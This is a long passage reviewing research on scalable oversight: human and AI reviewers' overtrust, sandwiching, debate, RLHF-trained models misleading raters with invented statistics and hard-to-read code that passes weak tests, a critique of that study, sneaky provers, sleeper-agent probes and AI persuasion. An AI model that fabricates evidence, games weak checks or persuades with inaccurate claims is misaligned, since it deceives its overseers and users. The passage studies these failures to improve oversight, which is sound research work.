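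Reviewers may skip checking if they trust the author too much. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked written briefs that could contain a wrong figure. The true error rate was 30%, but when reviewers believed it was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookup. When reviewers knew the true rate, all 40 reviews included one. The wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases in the first group and none in the second. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it. These reviewers were apparently language models following a prompt, and the task wasn't code review, so people who review code may behave differently. Still, the result fits Perry and colleagues' finding that participants with insecure code tended to trust the assistant more.

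### Judging the critic

People who can't judge a program reliably may not be able to judge a model's review of it either. Saunders and colleagues reply that confirming a bug is easier than finding one, and some evidence supports them. Raters who saw critiques of summaries reported about the same proportion of false flaws as raters who didn't, and contractors removed some of the nonexistent bugs from CriticGPT's reviews.

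But this advantage mostly applies to specific claims. McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities. In Saunders and colleagues' research, raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was better, no more often than they agreed about the summaries.

Even specific claims can be hard to check. CriticGPT reviewed an encryption program written by a participant in Perry and colleagues' study. It correctly warned that the program discarded the tag used to detect tampering, and it also objected to how the program imported a library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments described an invented bug, but a reader who doesn't know the library would struggle to tell which.

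A critic's omissions are harder to detect than its false alarms. A rater who doubts a comment can check the passage it refers to, but confirming that the critic missed nothing requires reviewing the whole program, which is the task the rater needed help with. A critic therefore makes it easier to reject bad work than to certify good work. Training on critic-assisted ratings could still improve a model by penalising more of its errors, but McAleese and colleagues assumed this benefit without testing it. They also warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

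Some researchers now use models to judge the critics as well. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied AI reviews of code changes that look right but are wrong. The three authors each checked 30 of the 90 changes. For one research question, however, Claude models defined what a good review should do and classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications. One of those models was also among the reviewers being tested.

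In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed AI reviews of research papers. Some of the reviews found problems in the papers' code, and experts praised this because human reviewers would rarely look there. For two of these criticisms, an expert checked the claim with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A criticism seemed correct to another expert, who could not be certain because they had not read all the code.

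## Non-experts checking specialist answers

Confirming a reported bug takes some knowledge of programming, and judging a point of law or a choice of surgical treatment takes knowledge that most people don't have. Non-experts can still question the model that gave the answer, search the web, or listen to arguments on both sides. To find out whether these methods make their judgements reliable, researchers need experts who know the right answers but take no part until the end.

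In 2021 Cotra proposed an experimental design for this and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't involve help from experts or anything experts have written. Once they are satisfied, experts check the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. If a technique keeps passing the experts' check, developers have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can answer.

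### People who chat with a model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice exams for students and professionals. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

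| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best score alone. Participants said two methods seemed to work on the exam questions. One was asking for individual facts before asking for an answer. The other was asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself.

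The figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each group for scoring far above the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for people supervising a model on unsolved problems. Even so, participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims. The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

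Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to planning software. The users can't fully specify or verify what they want, and an expert evaluates the result.

### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped with the exam questions. Participants who got an MMLU question right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none, and it was also lower when they restarted the conversation. The same patterns appeared in Bowman and colleagues' repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

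Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. This strategy would not have worked for QuALITY, where nobody had read the story. The length of the conversation made no significant difference on QuALITY.

A rough calculation shows how much people could gain by deferring to the model whenever they don't know the answer. Suppose that people either know the answer to a four-option question or guess at random. To score 57.2% alone, they must know 43% of the answers. If they defer to the model on the rest, and it gets 57.2% of those right, they will score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The close match must be partly luck, because questions that are hard for people are probably harder than average for the model too.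 People may also talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern in the transcripts. Still, the calculation shows that people and a model can score 18 points higher together than either does alone, even if no one examines the model's reasoning.

This strategy is no use for overseeing a model that knows more than its overseers, because on questions the person can't answer, it is only as accurate as the model.

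### Law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model's answers were right for three of each person's four questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also read a "one-turn debate", a pair of arguments written by the model, one for each answer. People who only chatted answered 69% correctly, significantly below the model. Those who also read the debates answered 73% correctly, not significantly different from the model.

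In the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people were right 55% of the time before chatting and 71% of the time afterwards, with the two groups combined. They gave the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. But the 71% overall accuracy implies that they were wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right, so they would have done better by always deferring to it.

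In 20 of the 72 successes, the model's replies happened to support the correct answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. So some people can catch errors in fields they don't know. People who read the one-turn debates were more accurate where the model was wrong, but they also trusted it less in general, and their overall improvement was not reliably larger.

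The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants:

1. estimated the probability that each answer was correct;
2. read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. revised their estimate;
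4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI; and
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 generated to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Among the first 67 participants, the group with the questions did significantly worse than the other, but this didn't happen among the remaining 39.

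### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

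Participants' notes show that many took a failure to find contradictory information as a sign that the answer was right. One who ended up more confident in a wrong legal answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another could not work out the law and sided with the AI because it is right "more often than not".

A non-expert who has 20 minutes to check a specialist's answer will often find no contradiction even if the answer is wrong. If non-experts find no contradiction in 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, then finding none should raise a person's confidence that an answer is right from 75% to only 77%.

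Probability theory makes a more general point. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A piece of evidence should change this by the logarithm of:

probability of finding the evidence if the answer is right / probability of finding it if the answer is wrong

This logarithm is never positive when averaged over wrong answers. People who judge the strength of evidence correctly will therefore, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more, or at least not gain any. The participants gained confidence, so they seem to have treated weak evidence as strong. But the experiment had only 12 wrong answers, and the web may have been unusually misleading on some of those questions.

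Research had some value, because participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The guidance could have directed them to the errors, but much of it was poor. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research. Recchia and colleagues think that some participants may have worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

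The researchers tested two simple kinds of help on questions with two options. They say their results reveal little about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds, and they don't conclude that scalable oversight is hopeless. Confirmation bias may also be weaker where checking is easier, for example because the judges are experts. The models were several generations old when the paper appeared in 2026, but better models don't necessarily make checking easier, because their errors may be rarer and harder to find.

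### Simple deference as the baseline

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers testing oversight methods should consider comparing them with what they call open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer and argues for it. A method is worse than simply accepting every answer if it takes 20 minutes per question and produces less accurate judgements.

How hard it is to beat deference depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of its answers that are right. Suppose that people who check its answers correct a share c of the wrong ones but spoil a share s of the right ones. Their accuracy is then:

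p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × c

Deferring gives an accuracy of p, so checking is better only if:

c / s > p / (1 − p)

To do better than accepting every answer from a model that is right half the time, people only have to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the first rate must be more than 3 times the second, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. In the preliminary experiment, people corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 18% of the right ones, a ratio of roughly 2.1, which was too low for a model that was right 75% of the time. If the model had been right only half the time, people behaving the same way would have scored 60%, against 50% for accepting every answer, and this would have looked like successful oversight.

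Raters who approve every specialist answer set a baseline for accuracy, but their approval can't replace oversight. They reward right and wrong answers equally, so a model learns nothing about correctness from them. A developer may reasonably prefer slightly less accurate judgements that do distinguish right answers from wrong ones, especially if errors are dangerous.

One way to counter deference is to send people only the cases where an AI rater is most likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI rater that searched the web judged whether each sentence was accurate. It agreed with the gold label 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of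 those verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI rater for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Help from the AI rater raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, when people saw only its search results and selected evidence. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. These results are encouraging, but as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful. The method also needs a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and people who do better than the model when that confidence is low. People may meet the second condition more often when checking a factual sentence with a search engine than when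 checking a point of evidence law.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as another form of help. Two equally capable models argue for different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. They hoped that training models to win would teach them to tell the truth, because an opponent can expose a lie. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

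Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mainly experienced student debaters. The debaters could read the story behind each QuALITY question, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with models as debaters.

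In the most recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-expert judges about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, rather than about a hidden story. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. A total of 507 people took part in their experiments with human judges.

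| Experiment | Debaters and advisers | Judges' accuracy without help | After a debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | near chance (50%) | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | near chance (50%) | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 58% | 49% |

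Debate usually helped judges more than consultancy did, but not with GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers defending wrong answers were more convincing and deceived judges 40% of the time. About half of judges' mistakes with human advisers happened when the judge failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence.

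In tests with a model as judge, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge's decisions more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This difference matters more as models improve. But the result depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

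In Carro and colleagues' study, the judges had no verified text and ended only 8 points above chance. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

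Debate also helped people who held strong prior views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. This is some evidence that debate can counter confirmation bias about a subject. Recchia and colleagues' participants instead started out believing that the model was probably right, and most debate experiments give judges no reason to believe this.

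### An adviser who is usually right

Michael and colleagues had their adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time so that the judge, as in a debate, would have no clue in advance about which answer was correct. The design was also meant to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and training has produced a model that argues equally well for both.

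When people use a model, however, it normally picks the answer itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer is then often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This resembles consultancy, except that a good model is right much more than half the time. A judge who always trusts an adviser that is wrong half the time scores 50%, so any tendency to trust it lowers accuracy in consultancy and makes debate look better. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, always trusting it gives 95% accuracy. A debate judge who is right 84% of the time is much more accurate than the unreliable adviser, but much less accurate than someone who defers to the reliable one.

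Carro and colleagues' results show how large this difference can be. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters, answered about 85% of their questions correctly when asked directly. People who read a debate answered 58% correctly, so they would have been right far more often if they had accepted Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Debate also seemed to lower that model's accuracy as a judge, from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

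In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with weaker models standing in for human judges. The tasks included GPQA, a set of very difficult graduate-level questions that Rein and colleagues designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the paper describes consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time, as a weak baseline. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise gave little or no advantage.

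They also let the adviser choose its own answer. Judges were then equally convinced by its right and wrong choices, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at recognising wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This can produce more accurate verdicts than deferring to the model if the model is wrong often enough. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had given human judges an advantage over a leading model that chose its own answers.

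## Whether feedback training teaches models to mislead their raters

Raters miss many errors even when nothing has made them harder to find. RLHF might make this worse by teaching a model general ways to make wrong answers look right. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens when nobody is trying to build a misleading model. They call the effect U-Sophistry, short for "unintended sophistry".

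Earlier experiments had left the question open. In some, a model exploited its training reward in obvious ways. For example, a summarisation model trained on ROUGE, an automatic score, produced barely readable summaries. In others, researchers had told a model to deceive people or had trained it on bad behaviour, which Wen and colleagues call I-Sophistry, for "intended". U-Sophistry, for "unintended", is harder to produce because the model gets only the training reward and never sees the raters' verdicts during training. Any trick it learns from that reward must also work on people for U-Sophistry to occur.

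### Two tasks and three training rewards

One task used questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories, with the options reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an answer and argue for it. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. The team began with two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They first trained both to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

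- **Task-specific reward (QuALITY):** a reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments. Khan and colleagues had collected these from people with no time limit.
- **General reward (QuALITY):** a reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two models.
- **Simple tests (APPS):** a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward imitated them.

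For the QuALITY answers, the team hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a practice round. It dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, it hired 20 students and kept 10, after dropping some for carelessness or for submitting work that looked like ChatGPT's.

Raters had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, and no rater judged the same question twice. Raters stated their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

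### More approval and more missed errors

Approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
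| APPS, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The abstract of Wen and colleagues' paper gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than random guessing.

A false positive rate can rise simply because a model's remaining errors are on harder questions. To prevent this, the team calculated the rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so each rate is based on about 100 wrong answers.

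Wen and colleagues also found no sign that raters made less effort with the trained models. On QuALITY, raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on the programs). The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049) because it depends on only ten people.

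Feedback training also changed how confident raters were when they accepted a wrong output. On QuALITY, more of them were fully confident. On the programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that programs for hard problems often have hidden bugs.

### Invented statistics and tangled programs

Both versions of the QuALITY model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' income. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the text, including precise estimates of the gains to the British, American and Australian economies. A rater approved the trained model's answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that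 the answer is correct."

The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Raters noticed these switches at once.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). In one example, the starting model put the key step in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model's program had nested loops and no helper functions, so the rater relied on tests, all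 of which the program passed. On the full set of APPS tests, it passed 26.8%, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, which the rater had rejected.

Some obvious signs of error also disappeared after training. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and raters easily spotted this. The trained model's program didn't contain that line but was still wrong. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater accepted it.

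The programming reward was for passing simple tests, so it is unsurprising that the programs got better at passing them. This caused harm because people check code in a similar way. A rater who tried large or unusual inputs would have caught more of the errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading outputs by probing the model's internal activity. Probing had worked almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. This may be because a sleeper agent has learned two distinct ways of behaving, while a model that fails to recognize its own mistake may have no internal sign of it for a probe to detect.

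### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Other researchers often cited these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was too unusual to serve as such evidence. They had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by running the original code for QuALITY with the general reward. As in the original training, the reward rose and correctness fell slightly.

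But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published also favored one letter, choosing B in 88.5% of cases. There would be no reason for this skew if the models' answers were based on the stories.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length of about 5,000. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. When the team asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for about 86% to 88% of the items. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered over 90% of the questions correctly with the full text. However, the shortened text had to settle the answer unambiguously to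 count as sufficient, so some of the items judged insufficient may still have contained useful clues.

By a rough calculation, this left little room for improvement. If the model can answer 12% to 14% of the questions from the text and has to guess between two options on the rest, it will get only 56% or 57% right, even with perfect use of the text. The original model started at about 52%. On these assumptions, correctness was almost certain to rise very little, whatever the reward.

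The reward models had even less information, because the code gave them only the question, the options and the model's argument, and none of the story. They could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded, so they couldn't distinguish a fabricated quotation from a real one. This is partial observability, as with the robot hand, except that here the reward models, rather than the human raters, lacked the information they needed.

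Chandna and colleagues say that the paper mentions neither of these features. That isn't quite right about the reward models, because a table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific one, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the language model's input, even though that model was given the opening. A reader could hardly have worked out from the table how the training was done.

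### The experiment with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can read 128,000 tokens. They also changed the instructions so that the language model reasoned before it answered and the reward model could see which quotations came word for word from the story.

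With all three changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so the model was now gaining reward largely by being right more often.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, the team kept the new model and new instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that wasn't given them. Correctness then stayed close to chance, so the large improvement depended on the full story. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must have stopped the decline. The team didn't run the experiment that would separate the two. Each run took eight large graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for their academic budget.

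This result fits poorly with the claim in Chandna and colleagues' own summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original run. If it had been, the hacking should have returned when they removed the text again. They argue that the original finding would be fragile under either explanation, since it would depend on an old model or on a particular prompt.

Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward going up while correctness goes down. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that human approval rose while correctness barely changed. A model that became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at chance would fit that finding but not the narrower definition. Only human raters could show whether the retrained models became more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues didn't recruit any. They also reran only one of the three settings,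 the one with the general reward. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same flaw because that reward model never saw the stories either.

### Programs under a length limit

The criticism is weaker for the programming task. The code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30% to 35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why raters found the programs hard to read. They didn't repeat the training for this task, and write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect.

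Another experiment in Wen and colleagues' appendix supports that view. They trained models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed every test, and had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. If the same length limits applied in this run, as seems likely, they can't be the main reason raters accepted so many wrong programs in the other run, and the weak tests are a better explanation.

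Wen and colleagues also took the improvement in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. For QuALITY this is only partial evidence, because it shows that the code could use a perfect reward, while the rewards in the main experiment came from models that had no way to determine which answers were right.

### What counts as unintended

In a reply included in the December 2025 version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate raters who can't check a long text in the time they have. They describe the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers give a known weakness so they can study its effects. They never told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so, so they consider the deception of human raters unintended even if the reward was easy to exploit. They add that shortened inputs are common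 in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The last point has some merit, but a company that wanted a model to answer questions about long documents would presumably notice that the model couldn't see them. The comparison with hurried raters is also imperfect. Wen and colleagues point out that the judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read the stories either. Unlike the reward models, however, those judges could see which quotations were genuine and, in the debates, also heard from an opponent.

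Many verdicts from real raters, even hurried ones, could also have trained a reward model to favour right answers slightly. With three minutes and the whole story, the raters in this experiment judged 57% to 59% of the starting model's answers correctly, which is poor but better than chance. Neither team trained on such verdicts, though doing so would have imitated ordinary RLHF more closely.

The word "unintended" therefore matters less than whether the model could earn its reward honestly. The model in the invented example could, so light training made its answers more correct. In the QuALITY experiment, the model could rarely tell which answer was correct, so it could improve almost nothing except its arguments.

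The results from the human raters still hold. People who had the full story, and who tried at least as hard as before, accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. Training against a reward that can't detect errors can therefore produce outputs that fool people, even if the model was never trained on people's reactions to them. It is still unclear whether ordinary training on annotator feedback does the same, and how strongly. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

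*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides later evidence from outside QuALITY and APPS. It compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common on one of its tests, Marketplace. This fits the theory that approval and honesty can diverge. It is weaker evidence about raters' errors, since an answer full of weasel words doesn't necessarily lead anyone to a wrong conclusion.

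### Correct solutions that are hard to check

If approval is an unreliable reward, developers might prefer to train on correctness wherever they can measure it. This removes the reward for persuasion, but it can leave people unable to follow the model's output. When Wen and colleagues trained their QuALITY model on correctness alone, its explanations became unconvincing because the reward depended only on which answer it chose. Raters often said they were unsure.

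Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI using grade-school maths problems. A model trained only to reach the right answer became highly accurate, but its solutions no longer looked much like human ones, and people with limited time found it difficult to tell whether they were correct. Maths at this level is easy for the people who checked it, so the difficulty came from how the model wrote, not from the problems.

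The team's remedy makes a large model, the prover, write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can check. The prover plays two roles, one helpful and one "sneaky". Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the new verifier. In its helpful role it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in its sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

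The sneaky solutions train the verifier on errors that look right. As the verifier improves, the helpful prover has to write solutions that are easy to distinguish from convincing but incorrect ones.

The aim is to satisfy two conditions from the theory of proof systems. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution a prover of the same kind could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers respond as well as possible. The proof allows provers to be any deterministic function, which real language models are not, so in practice the team looked only for progress towards the two conditions.

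Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. As the helpful prover's solutions became easier for a small model to check, people also judged them more accurately, although no person had taken part in the game.

As the sneaky prover learned to fool the verifier, its errors grew subtler, so people became less accurate at judging its solutions. This supports one step in Wen and colleagues' argument, that the tricks a model learns for fooling an automatic judge can also fool people. But Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong, so the result is an example of I-Sophistry and doesn't show how often a model would discover such tricks in ordinary training.

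With this remedy, however, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss by training one model only to solve problems and a second, called a translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that is easy to check.

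Both training steps need problems with known answers, since the reward depends on whether each solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues leave cases without known answers to future work. Developers most need human judgement in those cases, and the method could help there only if a model that learned to write clearly about maths also wrote clearly about other subjects.

### Persuasion by current models

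The models that misled Wen and colleagues' raters had 7 billion parameters and are now far behind the best systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive much stronger models are when persuasion is the goal. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

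In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to persuade by providing information. For comparison, some participants chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

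| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

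The AI's lead depended on speed and length. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so how many claims a persuader made seems to have mattered more than whether they were accurate.

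Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Few people could have checked the claims, since 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds for each, including time to read and reply.

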